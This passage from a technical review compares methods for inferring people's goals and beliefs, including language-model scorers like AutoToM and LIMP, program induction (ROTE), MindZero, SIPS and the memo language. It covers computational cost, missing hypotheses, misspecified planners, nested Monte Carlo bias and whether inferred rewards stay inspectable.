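| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs, up to four deep | 50.0 | 72.5 |

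On the MuMA-ToM questions about beliefs about goals, AutoToM scored 79.0% and LIMP scored 68.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 63.6% in this table, well above the 50.6% that Shi and colleagues measured, probably because it received the merged text from LIMP's early steps instead of video frames. This higher score reduces LIMP's lead over GPT-4o from 26 points to 13.

The choice of variables matters most when there are two people. When Zhang and colleagues restricted AutoToM to a single-agent model with no variable for another person's goal, its score on MuMA-ToM fell to 50.8%. That also explains why BIP-ALM scored 76.7% on the one-person questions of MMToM-QA but only 33.9% on MuMA-ToM.

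For deeper nesting, AutoToM draws a single possible state from a person's belief and treats it as the world one level down, which keeps the number of samples from multiplying at each level. This discards the person's uncertainty. In the Construction example, Bob was 52% sure that Alice wanted the teal block, and the observer was 82% sure that Bob was helping. If a single draw replaced Bob's belief, the observer's confidence would be 94% or 50%, depending on the draw. AutoToM's accuracy on Hi-ToM still fell less than GPT-4o's. Between questions about an object's real location and questions at four levels of nesting, AutoToM fell from 95.0% to 55.0% and GPT-4o from 92.5% to 25.0%. The individual figures are rough because there were only 40 questions per level.

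AutoToM used about 30 calls to GPT-4o and 11,300 tokens (pieces of words) per question. Without the step that drops improbable values, it used 53% more tokens and was about as accurate.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Sclar and colleagues, introduced thought tracing, a similar method that keeps several hypotheses about a person's mental state and has a language model propose and evaluate them as the story goes on.

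### One model on both sides of the scale

AutoToM lists each hypothesis once and sums the probabilities over the list, so it doesn't need to divide by a proposal probability. That division corrects for the extra weight a hypothesis gets when a network proposes it more often, and a list without repeats adds no such weight. The likelihoods can still be biased towards some hypotheses, because the same model proposes the hypotheses and estimates how well they fit.

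With a planner, each wasted step lowers a goal's likelihood by an amount that follows from β. A log probability from GPT-4o is not tied to route length in this way. It measures how probable a piece of text is under the model, so it can be accurate for an action like lying but inaccurate for one like walking past a silver trophy. AutoToM's likelihoods can also be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, which is when accuracy matters most for the posterior.

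A single error can also affect every hypothesis. In one MuMA-ToM episode, Sarah tells Michael that the wine is in the bathroom cabinet, but it isn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly reports that he took wine out of the cabinet. LIMP reconstructs the starting state from the actions, so it places the wine in the cabinet and concludes that Sarah was helping. Scoring couldn't catch this error because every score used the same false starting state. A weak scorer causes broader failures. Shi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't handle the concept of hindering, and LIMP scored below chance on questions about intentions when it used that model.

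Most of these results come from 2024 models. In the newest test, from the MindZero paper, Zhang and colleagues reran both methods with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. In the table, "Home" is MMToM-QA, and "Grid" is a version of Construction in which a simulated person carries blocks. Each Grid question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Questions | Language model | Alone | With thought tracing | With AutoToM |
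|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Home | GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 73.5 | – | – |
| Home | Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| Grid | GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Grid | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | 64.0 | 47.0 |
| Grid | Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7 | – | – |

On the home questions, explicit scoring still helps GPT-5.2, but less than it helped GPT-4o. AutoToM added 31.5 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and adds 11.5 to GPT-5.2's, or 3 if GPT-5.2 reasons at length before it answers. AutoToM's own accuracy barely changed, from 75.5% with GPT-4o to 76.5% with GPT-5.2. If that pattern continues, this kind of scoring may add little to newer models on these questions.

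The grid results are worse for the idea. These questions depend on counting steps, which a planner does exactly, and AutoToM performed close to chance because it used a language model's likelihoods. With Gemini 3 Flash, AutoToM did much worse than the model alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the two methods worked from a text transcript with coordinates while the plain models saw an image. But a planner's likelihoods would be close to perfect here, because the simulated person follows a Boltzmann planner.

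### Guesses that can be run

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, keep the language model out of the scoring by having it write programs. Their method, ROTE, is based on the observation that much everyday behaviour follows a script. For example, you can predict what a pedestrian at a crossing will do from the script for crossings, without knowing where they are going.

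ROTE prompts a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, such as "carry each toy in the living room to a chair". It then runs each program on the situations the agent faced and compares the program's actions with the agent's. The likelihood of a step is 1 − ε if the program chose the observed action, and ε divided by the number of other actions if it did not. A prior favours short programs. ROTE then predicts the agent's next action by a weighted vote among the programs with the highest posteriors.

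Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A matching step has likelihood 0.9 and a mismatch has 0.02, so each extra match multiplies a program's weight by 45. After ten steps, a program that got nine right outweighs one that got seven right by about 2,000 to 1. But a program that lists the ten observed actions in order has a higher likelihood than either, although it is useless for predicting the eleventh. Only the prior favoring short programs can offset this advantage, so inference depends more on that prior than it did on the priors over goals.

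Running a program shows whether it reproduces an action, without relying on the judgment of the language model that wrote it. This separates the proposer from the scorer, as a planner does, but doesn't assume that the agent is rational. For example, a program with a loop can easily explain a person patrolling a room for no reason, which is hard to explain with a goal.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in Construction and in Partnr, a household robot simulator, with open language models of 8 to 16 billion parameters. They report that ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included AutoToM, a network trained to imitate the agents, and a language model that predicted the next action directly. ROTE predicted human players' next actions in Construction about as well as other people did.

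The simulated agents in the Construction test followed ten programs that the researchers had written by hand, which favors a method that looks for programs. The agents in Partnr and the human players didn't follow those programs, so their results are stronger evidence. A program can also predict what someone does next without containing a goal, so a helper who wants to know what the person is trying to achieve has to work that out from the code.

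### Scoring during training only

MindZero moves the scorer into training. For each situation, the network generates 32 answers, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's score is the reward described in the previous section, which combines the likelihoods and priors of the goals listed in the answer with a bonus for spreading probability over several of them.

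What the network learns depends on where the likelihoods come from. A planner supplied them in the grid, while Qwen3-235B, an open language model with 235 billion parameters, supplied both the likelihoods and the prior in the home. There, the proposer is much smaller than the scorer, so the two needn't share every mistake, but the proposer learns any systematic error in the larger model's judgments.

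The prior turned out to stop the network from raising its reward by proposing goals with too many objects. A goal that includes every object in the kitchen makes any pick-up look sensible. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part of the signal contributes by testing a helper in 16 simulated household episodes, with the same kind of speedup measure as in the NOPA tests.

| Version of MindZero | Speedup |
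|---|---|
| Full training signal | 19.1% |
| No prior over goals | 17.0% |
| A single goal instead of a list | 10.3% |
| No bonus for spreading probability | 5.2% |

Without the bonus, the network became confident in one goal too early. In the same test, GPT-5.2 reached 9.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 17.7%, and the untrained small network 2.3%. Twelve students then did four of the chores themselves. MindZero sped them up by 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%, but the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. The untrained small network sped them up by 2.6% overall but slowed them down on two of the four chores.

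On the question sets, MindZero scored 95.0% in the grid with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its best score in the home was 77.8%, with a 3-billion-parameter model. That was higher than AutoToM's score with any open model but lower than its score with Gemini 3 Flash. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, MindZero used about a fourteenth of AutoToM's computation per home question.

MindZero scored 95% in the grid, against 64% or less for both explicit methods. The planner that supplied the training likelihoods is probably part of the reason, but MindZero also trained on 2,400 questions from the same generator as the test, while the other methods had no training. In the separate test of helping in the grid, MindZero gave a speedup of over 20% and GPT-5.2 gave none, but only MindZero's instructions included the fact that the simulated person always picks up the nearer block first.

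After training, MindZero has no likelihood to recompute. If a wall goes up or the person turns out to be careless, an observer with a planner can change the map or lower β and score the goals again. MindZero can only take in the new situation and produce another list of goals, with probabilities that the network writes. The paper's appendix mentions a sequential Monte Carlo step that carries goals from one moment to the next in the household tasks, but it doesn't explain how the step weights them. In the grid, the planner from training could rescore the list at run time, since two goals need only two plans per moment, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying this.

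MindZero also can't yet answer the question about Sarah and David, because it doesn't model people who reason about each other. The researchers plan to add this. The training signal would then require likelihoods from a planner that reasons about another person's goal. This nested computation made inverse planning slow, but it would be needed only during training.

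## How much computation is saved?

MindZero answers quickly because its planner ran during training, but that planning still took computing time. Whether a hybrid saves computation depends on what the researchers measure. Some count the hypotheses that the planner scores, some measure running time, and a few also report how much training the system took. These measures can lead to different conclusions, because a system can score a fifteenth of the hypotheses and run no faster than one that scores them all.

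### Hypotheses, seconds and training

A planner call works out how an agent would act under one hypothesis. Let c be the time for one call and r the time for one pass through the network. At each step, exact inference over H hypotheses takes H · c, while a hybrid that scores N of them takes N · c + r. The hybrid is faster only if

r < (H − N) · c

In Construction, where scoring six hypotheses was about as accurate as scoring all 90, the network saves time only if it runs faster than the 84 planner calls it avoids. A network would easily be fast enough in a system like SIMPLE, where every call simulates a whole animation. The margin is smaller in Construction, because a breadth-first search on a grid of 400 squares takes very little time.

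The formula also assumes one call per hypothesis at each step. Jha and colleagues draw new hypotheses after every move, and each new one must also be scored on all the earlier moves. With six new hypotheses per step and no stored results, an episode of T steps takes 6 × T(T + 1)/2 calls. Exact inference keeps the same 90 hypotheses throughout, so it takes 90 × T calls. The two totals are equal at 29 steps, and in longer episodes the hybrid makes more calls than exact inference. If the hybrid stores the likelihoods of goals the network has already proposed, it never computes more likelihoods than exact inference would.

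The systems described so far report different parts of the cost.

| System | Hypotheses or samples | Time | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a waypoint (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues) | – | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, against 10 to 30 without the network | 10,000 planner runs |
| Construction and Driving (Jha and colleagues) | 6 of 90 and 9 of 72 | None in the main text | No episode counts in the main text |
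| Household helper (Puig and colleagues) | 20 draws from 661 goals | Counted in the person's steps, not seconds | 6,000 episodes |
| Car at an intersection (Liu and colleagues, 2024) | 1,000 samples, none scored | 0.007 seconds | 14 hours |

The available timings are most complete for the intersection system. Training took 50,400 seconds, and each inference saves about seven seconds by not solving a game for every sample, so the time saved equals the training time after about 7,200 inferences. A car that plans ten times a second makes that many in 12 minutes. This is only a rough estimate because the two timings come from different games. Solving games for ten of the samples in each inference, to check them, would hardly change the estimate.

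### When training pays for itself

The same sum works with planner calls. Suppose training uses M simulated episodes, each of which takes P planner calls. Ignoring the network's own computation, training pays for itself after

M · P / (H − N)

episodes of use. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the sizes of the hypothesis spaces, which come from Construction. Suppose there are 10,000 training episodes. In each one, a simulated Bob has to consider all 45 of Alice's possible goals before he can help or hinder her, so each episode takes 45 planner calls and the whole training set takes 450,000. Each later episode scores six hypotheses instead of 90 and saves 84 calls. Training therefore pays for itself after 450,000 / 84, or about 5,400 episodes. Counting the calls at every step instead of once per episode gives the same answer if the episodes are equally long.

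The number of episodes needed to offset the training computation depends heavily on how the simulated agents reason. If Bob uses a network trained at the level below and considers three goals instead of 45, generating the training set takes 30,000 calls, which are offset after about 360 episodes. The lower network also needs its own training set. Simulating Alice alone 10,000 times, at one call each, would add about 120 episodes whether Bob considers three goals or 45. Jha and colleagues used the earlier networks in this way for Driving, but simulated both agents with exact inference for Construction.

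A larger hypothesis space doesn't necessarily lower the break-even point. If the simulated Bob always does exact inference, P grows with H. With P equal to half of H, as in this example, the break-even point stays near M/2, or 5,000 episodes, no matter how many goals there are. It becomes much lower in large problems only if the simulated agents also use proposals. With 9,000 hypotheses and the same six proposals, it would be about three episodes. In practice, a network for 9,000 hypotheses would need more training data and more than six proposals, but the advantage would probably still be large.

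All these calculations leave out the computation used to train the network by gradient descent, as well as the time researchers spend designing the network and testing versions that don't work.

### A network against a faster planner

SIPS saves time without any training by planning less for each goal. In its 2020 tests, it took 0.86 seconds per step on average in the maze with keys and gems, against 154 seconds for the Boltzmann method. *Research Statement* (Tan, 2024) reports 13 milliseconds per step for SIPS on a gem maze, and between 10 and 75 actions per second on a single processor. The 13-millisecond figure is about 65 times faster than the one from 2020, though the mazes may differ. The speedup involved no neural network. It probably came partly from better software, since Tan, who led the SIPS work and publishes as Tan Zhi-Xuan, also wrote a compiler for the language that describes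 the planning problems. A wall-clock comparison between a hybrid and an explicit planner can therefore go out of date when somebody rewrites the planner.

The speed-up also depends on the problem and on which part of the running time is measured. Tan describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which include the Boltzmann method. The 2020 figures for the gem maze fit that range, with SIPS about 180 times faster per step and 1,000 times faster to start. In the other problems, SIPS was 38 times faster per step at inferring the goal of a simulated attack on a computer network, 15 times faster in Block Words with five candidate words, and 16 times slower in the small taxi problem.

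Mann's MIT thesis, *Neural Bayesian goal inference for symbolic planning domains* (2021), compared SIPS with neural networks that infer the goal directly. The problems are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes a world as a list of facts, such as which block is on which, and an action by the facts it changes. Neural networks take arrays of numbers as input, so Mann first had to devise ways to convert the facts into arrays.

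When the training problems were representative of the test problems, the networks were about as accurate as SIPS in the later part of each sequence and took far less amortized time. SIPS was more accurate in the early steps and when the test problems were less like the training problems. Mann concludes that SIPS with a neural proposal could combine the speed of the networks with the accuracy of the planner, but did not test this hybrid.

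The early steps matter because a helper that recognises the goal only near the end has little left to help with. A weak network needs more proposals in these steps, but they add little to the total computation. If the observer in the invented example needs 30 hypotheses in the first third of an episode and six afterwards, the average is 14, and the break-even point rises only from about 5,400 episodes to 5,900. So it makes sense to use a larger N early in an episode and a smaller one later.

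The later version of SIPS for Block Words is close to the hybrid that Mann proposed, but it uses letter statistics instead of a neural network. Tan reports that it takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action and matches the accuracy of exact inference over as many as 800 goals.

### Making exact inference itself fast

A programmer can score all the hypotheses at once on a graphics processor (GPU) instead of scoring fewer of them, because exact inference mostly repeats the same operations on many numbers. In Construction, Alice's action probabilities could fill an array with one row for each of her 45 goals and one column for each action. To model Bob's inference, the program takes the column for the action he saw, multiplies it by the prior and divides by the total. A model of the observer can then reuse the result instead of computing Bob's belief again. Because the array includes every goal,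 this method needs no proposal and has no sampling noise.

Writing such code by hand is difficult and error-prone, especially for nested models. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo, a language that turns a description of the agents into array operations for JAX. JAX is a Google library that compiles these operations to run on CPUs or GPUs.

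The developers' page for *memo* reports speed-ups of 3,000 times or more. *Building computational models of social cognition in memo*, a conference tutorial by Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner, gives a more typical range of 100 to 1,000 times over previous approaches, with four to five times fewer lines of code than handwritten versions. These figures come from memo's developers and their collaborators. They compare memo with older ways of running such models, so they don't show how memo would perform against a hybrid on the same hardware.

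The savings include people's time. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, researchers could spend weeks writing a model and sometimes waited days for its results. memo also rejects programs in which an agent uses information it couldn't have, such as when Bob's choice depends directly on a goal that only Alice knows. This mistake is easy to make in nested models and would be just as harmful in a hybrid's planner. The compiled code supports gradient descent on the model's parameters, so a researcher can fit β to people's judgments without training a network.

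Parallel hardware makes proposals less useful in small problems. If a GPU can run 1,000 planner calls at once, 90 calls take about as long as six. A hybrid that adds a network pass would be slower than exact inference, even though it scores a fifteenth of the hypotheses. It would still use less electricity for planning. With a million hypotheses, exact inference would take 1,000 rounds on the same GPU, and a hybrid with 1,000 proposals would take one round.

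Even a 1,000-fold speed-up allows only a small increase in problem size. With ten goals per agent, each added agent multiplies the computation by ten, so the speed-up offsets three more agents. With 100 hypotheses per level of reasoning, it offsets one more level, with a factor of ten left over.

memo also works only with finite tables. Its developers suggest cutting an infinite space down to a large finite one, such as the million shortest programs, or dividing a continuous quantity into small steps. For particle filters and similar methods, they recommend a different language, though they advise modellers to check first that they really need them.

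The table of states can be a bigger obstacle than the list of goals. Two agents and ten blocks on a grid of 400 squares can be arranged in up to 400¹² ways, or about 10³¹. No computer can store a table that large, so a modeller would have to leave out most of the blocks. Jha and colleagues avoid the table by having the planner search for a route from the current position. These searches are harder to run in parallel because each takes a different number of steps.

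Better sampling can also reduce computation. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, 2023) borrow ideas from path tracing, a computer graphics method that follows random paths of light through a scene. They report that their algorithm needs only a handful of samples on a wide variety of inference problems.

### When a learned proposal is worth training

Training a network rarely makes sense for a psychology experiment. The Block Words study had 16 scenarios and the PHASE test set had 100 animations, far below the thousands at which training would start to save computation. Researchers can also run exact inference overnight if the hypothesis space is small enough. A problem with 90 hypotheses and a planner that fits in a table is a good candidate for compiled code, even if it has to be solved many times.

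A learned proposal is most useful when each planner call takes a long time, the planner's states don't fit in a table, and the system will make many inferences in similar situations. A self-driving car meets these conditions, and a household robot might if its makers use the same network in many homes. If the network must process 5,400 episodes to save as much computation as its training used, a robot that watches ten chores a day in one home would take about a year and a half to get there. If 10,000 homes shared the network, they would reach that number in under two hours.

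Sharing a trained network works only if the homes are similar enough. The drone network of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues learned a single map, and for a building that drones rarely visit, training another network might take more planner runs than it would ever save. Mann's results also suggest caution, since the networks were less accurate than SIPS when the test problems were less like the training ones. Where the situation changes often, a proposal that takes little computation to train may be the better choice even if it is less accurate. The letter model in Block Words, for example, learned by counting letter sequences, which takes so little computation that saving very few planner calls would make it worthwhile.

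## What if the true goal is never proposed, or the planner is wrong?

A hybrid saves computation by leaving most goals unscored, so it gives a wrong answer when the true goal is one of them. It also gives a wrong answer when the planner is a poor model of the agent, even if the proposals are good. Nested reasoning adds another source of error because a rough estimate at one level becomes an input to the next.

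### A missing goal that improves the diagnostics

In the four-goal example, A had an exact posterior of 0.77 and B had 0.19. Suppose that nobody in the training data ever wanted A, so the network proposes B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Ten draws in those proportions give this:

| Goal | Draws | Weight of one draw | Total weight | Estimated posterior | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
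| A | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| B | 6 | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| C | 2 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| D | 2 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The usual diagnostics look better. The effective sample size rises from 3.3 to 7.8, because the heavily weighted As are gone and most of the remaining weights are similar. The largest weight's share of the total, which Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend checking, falls from 0.38 to 0.14.

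The average weight estimates P(a), the probability of the observed actions under the whole model. When A is never proposed, it falls from 0.130 to 0.030, and the missing 0.100 is A's prior times its likelihood. But an observer who sees only 0.030 can't tell that a goal is missing without a value to compare it with, because P(a) also shrinks with every extra action and is low for anyone who behaves unusually.

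### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to take a fixed share of the draws uniformly from all the goals, so that every goal has some chance of appearing, and use the mixed probability as q in the weights. The table shows the effect when the rest of the draws come from the network that never proposes A. The last column is the number of draws needed to reach the original effective sample size of 3.3.

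| Share of uniform draws | Probability of proposing A | Chance that ten draws include A | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 0.025 | 22% | 78 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 74% | 16 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 94% | 8 |

A small uniform share makes the method correct in the long run, but results vary widely between runs. With a 10% share and ten draws, about three runs in four miss A, while a run that draws A once gives it a posterior of about 0.93. A large share helps in this example only because there are four goals and the network is bad. In the Block Words scenario, which has 807 possible words, a 10% share would give a word the network never proposes one chance in 8,070 per draw, so ten draws would include it in about one run in 800.

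Another remedy is to keep proposing goals as actions arrive, as the algorithms for Block Words and Construction do. This helps if the new actions change what the network proposes, but not if the network gives A zero probability whatever the actions are.

The drawback, as in those two algorithms, is that the planner must score each late proposal on all the earlier actions, which may not always be worthwhile. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues subtracted a penalty for computation from the reward for accurate guesses in Block Words, the hybrid did better than exact inference. It also did better than unscored guessing over a wide range of penalties, but unscored guessing could do better if the penalty for planning was high enough.

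The observer can also add a hypothesis that the agent wants something else, and score it every time, whether or not the network proposes it. This hypothesis needs its own likelihood, and the simplest choice is to assume the agent moves at random. If the agent made two moves with four options each, that likelihood is 1/16, or 0.0625. Suppose "something else" has a prior of 0.1, and the four goals share the rest equally.

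| Goals that the network proposes | Posterior for "something else" | Most probable listed goal |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.05 | A, 0.73 |
| B, C and D | 0.19 | B, 0.67 |
| C and D | 0.57 | C, 0.41 |

The extra "something else" hypothesis does little harm when the true goal is on the list. It becomes the most probable hypothesis when the listed goals explain the actions worse than random movement does, as when A and B are both missing. When only A is missing, B still explains the actions fairly well, so "something else" gains less probability. A missing goal is hardest to detect when it is similar to one on the list. Raising the prior for "something else" makes missing goals easier to detect, but an assistant would then hesitate more often when it had the right goal.

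The random agent also provides the missing baseline for P(a). With all four goals, the estimate of P(a) is 0.130, about twice the random agent's 0.0625. Without A, the estimate is half the random agent's value.

Robots that learn from physical corrections face the same problem. Dragan (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, points out that methods which track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct but don't check whether any of them is. For example, someone might push a robot arm because she wants it to stay further away from her, when no objective in the robot's list includes distance from people. The robot then changes some other objective that she didn't mean to correct. The proposed method estimates how relevant each push is to the listed objectives and learns less from pushes that seem irrelevant. It reduced unintended learning in a study where people corrected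 a real robot arm, but it also learns more slowly from corrections that are relevant but clumsy.

### A habit that looks like a goal

Even an observer who scores every goal can be wrong about the agent. Suppose the woman in the corridor wants the library today, but she has gone to the café every morning for a year and turns left without thinking. She takes two steps before she notices. The café's posterior at that point depends on the observer's model of her:

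| Observer's model | Probability of the café |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.98 |
| β = 2 | 0.9997 |
| β could be 0.5, 1 or 2 | 0.97 |
| β = 1, but one trip in five starts with a habitual left turn | 0.78 |

A better proposal would not change the first row, because the calculation already covers both goals. A network trained on simulated agents with β = 1 would agree with the planner, so no disagreement between them would warn the observer.

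Letting β vary barely helps, because two steps to the left fit a careful walker who wants the café much better than a careless one who wants the library. The habit can serve as an alternative explanation to the goal only if someone has thought of it and written it into the model.

The planner also responds slowly when she turns round. With β = 1, her first step back lowers the café's probability only to 0.88, and her second returns it to 0.5. The Boltzmann rule treats the noise in each step as independent, so it cannot represent a mistake that someone has just noticed.

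Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw this in their 2020 maze experiments. On one path, an agent who wanted the blue gem had to go back for a second key. When the agent turned back, people and SIPS, which models limited planning, switched their inference to the blue gem, while the Boltzmann model still gave the yellow one a high probability. The correlation with people's judgments on that path was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the Boltzmann model.

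An assistant can also go wrong by treating its own actions, alongside the person's, as evidence of the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against this in their later work on following instructions. Suppose the assistant would stand still at each step with probability 0.1 under a joint plan for moving a sofa, and 0.9 under a joint plan for moving a lamp. If it stands still for three steps because it hasn't finished computing, the odds shift towards the lamp by a factor of 729, and it concludes that nobody needs its help.

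### How much accuracy a wrong planner loses

In the 2020 SIPS paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested what happens when the observer's planner is wrong. They fixed the observer's model of the agent, including an average search budget of 38 states per plan, and then showed it agents that planned differently. The table gives the share of cases in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the path. Random guessing would give 0.33 in the gem maze and 0.20 in Block Words, which had five candidate words in this test.

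| Agent being watched | Gem maze | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as the observer assumes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Searches 8 states on average | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Searches more erratically | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Follows a Boltzmann policy | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Plans optimally | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Estimates distances better than assumed | 0.90 | – |
| Estimates distances worse than assumed | – | 0.43 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

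Accuracy falls most in Block Words, where it halves when the agent uses a cruder estimate of its distance from the goal than assumed. A missing proposal can't explain this, because SIPS started with particles for every word. In the maze, however, a wrong model did no harm when the agent planned better than assumed, since a direct route is easy to interpret.

The experiment doesn't show how much of each loss comes from the wrong model. An agent that searches only eight states behaves more randomly, so its goal would be harder to infer even with the right model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same paths again with the correct settings. Most of the figures appear to be fractions of 30 paths, which would make the standard error about 0.08, so only large differences are clear.

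The human results are encouraging because nobody knows exactly how people plan. Accuracy fell by 14 points in Block Words and rose slightly in the maze. But the results come from five pilot participants solving small puzzles with three or five possible goals, where they had little chance to form habits.

A wrong model of how deeply someone reasons also matters. In the pursuit through Bremen, Seaman and colleagues had the chaser model the runner as either avoiding being seen or ignoring the chaser. When the runner was evasive, the chaser found the runner in 28 of 50 episodes with the right model and 18 of 50 with the wrong one, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 39). When the runner ignored the chaser, the chaser succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes with either model, so assuming too much sophistication did no harm there.

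### Why more samples don't always help

Nesting one estimate inside another causes a different error, even if every model is right. In the Construction example, Bob carried the teal block west, towards Alice. If he does exact inference, he believes with probability 0.57 that she wants it. An observer who represents his belief with a few draws from that posterior gets a different answer. The table shows the average probability of Bob's step when the observer repeats the calculation very many times.

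| Draws for Bob's belief | Step probability if helping | If hindering | Posterior that Bob is helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.132 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.114 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.100 | 0.836 |
| Exact belief | 0.510 | 0.096 | 0.841 |

Extra repetitions don't remove the gap, because the Boltzmann rule is nonlinear. With one draw, Bob's estimated belief is either 0 or 1, so a hinderer's probability of going west is 0.25 or 0.04. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.132, whereas the probability at the average belief is 0.096.

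Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that, in general, if the inner estimate is noisy but right on average, applying a function that curves upwards to it gives a result that is too high on average, and applying one that curves downwards gives a result that is too low. In a test problem with a known answer, they increased the number of outer samples while keeping the number of inner samples fixed, and the estimate converged to the wrong number at the normal speed.

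Recent work outside goal inference finds the same pattern. In *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026), a paper on financial risk, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of inner samples. The errors in the table above (0.046, 0.024 and 0.005) follow this closely. In *Neural Non-Equilibrium Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Corrected Boltzmann Sampling* (2026), a nested estimate kept rising as the inner samples increased from 8 to 512, with smaller changes after 128. A practical check, which needs no exact solution, is to increase the inner samples and see whether the answer changes.

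A linear function causes no bias, so the likelihood estimates in the waypoint illustration, which is based on the method of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, averaged exactly 0.10. Averaging their logarithms gives −2.347, while the logarithm of 0.10 is −2.303. The gap of 0.044 equals the KL divergence from the network's guesses to the true posterior over waypoints, so averaging log-likelihoods brings the network's errors back into the score.

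Each additional level of nesting also slows convergence. Rainforth and colleagues show that, for smooth functions and samples divided optimally between levels, the mean squared error shrinks as 1/T^(2/(D+2)), where T is the total number of samples and D is the number of nested estimates. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes 100 times as many samples without nesting, 1,000 times with one nested estimate, 10,000 with two and 100,000 with three.

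### Ways to avoid the bias

Enumeration works when the inner problem is small. An observer who scores all 45 of Alice's goals computes Bob's belief without sampling noise, and so without the bias that noise causes. Rainforth and colleagues also show that if the outer quantity has only finitely many values, estimating the inner quantity separately for each value restores the ordinary Monte Carlo convergence rate.

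Seaman and colleagues changed the quantity they estimate. Their chaser weights a route by exp(αR), where R is the time the runner would be in view. They average this exponential over imagined runners, instead of taking the exponential of the average R. Any number of runners gives an unbiased estimate of the average exponential.

This also describes a different chaser, because the method removes the bias by assuming that it prefers gambles. With α = 1, a route that keeps the runner in view for one step under every guess gets a weight of 2.72. A route that keeps the runner in view for no steps half the time and two steps otherwise gets 4.19, although the average time in view is the same.

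A program can also estimate the answer with few inner samples, then add a correction for using more. It picks the size of the correction at random and divides the correction by the probability of picking that size. *Optimal Quantum Speedups for Repeatedly Nested Expectation Estimation* (2026) shows that such a scheme is unbiased for repeated nesting if the size has no upper limit, but biased if the program caps it. Without a cap, an occasional run will take very long, which is a problem for a car that must decide within a tenth of a second.

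### Errors that pass into the next training set

Learned proposals can carry errors up to higher levels of reasoning, and extra samples can't fix those errors. Jha and colleagues avoided this in Construction by simulating both agents with exact inference, but in Driving each goal network learned from drivers that used the lower-level networks.

Suppose a level-1 network in Construction never proposed that Alice wants the teal block. A simulated Bob who wanted to help would have no reason to carry it towards her, and would step west 25% of the time instead of 51%. A level-2 network trained on such episodes would learn that a step west is no evidence of whether Bob is helping.

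The importance weights at level 2 wouldn't correct this, because the observer's planner gets Bob's belief from the same level-1 network. The planner would also give the step a probability of 25% whether Bob was helping or hindering, so the posterior for helping would stay at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.84. Drawing some of the level-1 proposals uniformly would let the missing goal appear in both the training data and the scores.

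In Driving, inference with nine particles was about as accurate as exact inference, so the errors that built up over two levels were probably small. But each driver had only three possible goals, so a network was unlikely to overlook one. Researchers could test a harder case in Construction, which is small enough to simulate the same episodes with exact inference and again with the lower-level networks, and then compare the resulting level-2 networks.

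## Does the reward stay explicit and open to inspection?

A person could catch many of these errors by looking at the goal that the system inferred and correcting it. That works only if the goal is a variable that people can find, read and change. Four questions test for this:

1. Can a person read the inferred goal or reward? "Yellow next to teal" is readable, and a row of unlabelled numbers inside a network is not.
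2. Does the goal drive the prediction? A network can output a goal and a prediction side by side without using one to make the other. To check, change the goal, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes as it should.
3. Can someone change the goal and recompute the behaviour? If the woman in the corridor says that she wants the library after all, the observer should be able to work out her new route.
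4. Can a person see which alternatives the system considered, and how they compared?

The table shows whether the reward stays explicit and open to inspection in each design described so far. The last row covers a newer network from *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). People can edit the network's estimates of beliefs and preferences.

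| Design | Readable? | Drives the prediction? | Can be changed and rerun? | Alternatives a person can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every goal, with its probability |
| Proposals checked by a planner (Block Words, SIMPLE, Construction, the household helper) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The sampled goals only |
| Driving games (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | One value in 2022, 1,000 unscored samples in 2024 |
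| Language model as scorer (LIMP, AutoToM) | Yes | Not guaranteed | Partly | The listed hypotheses, with probabilities |
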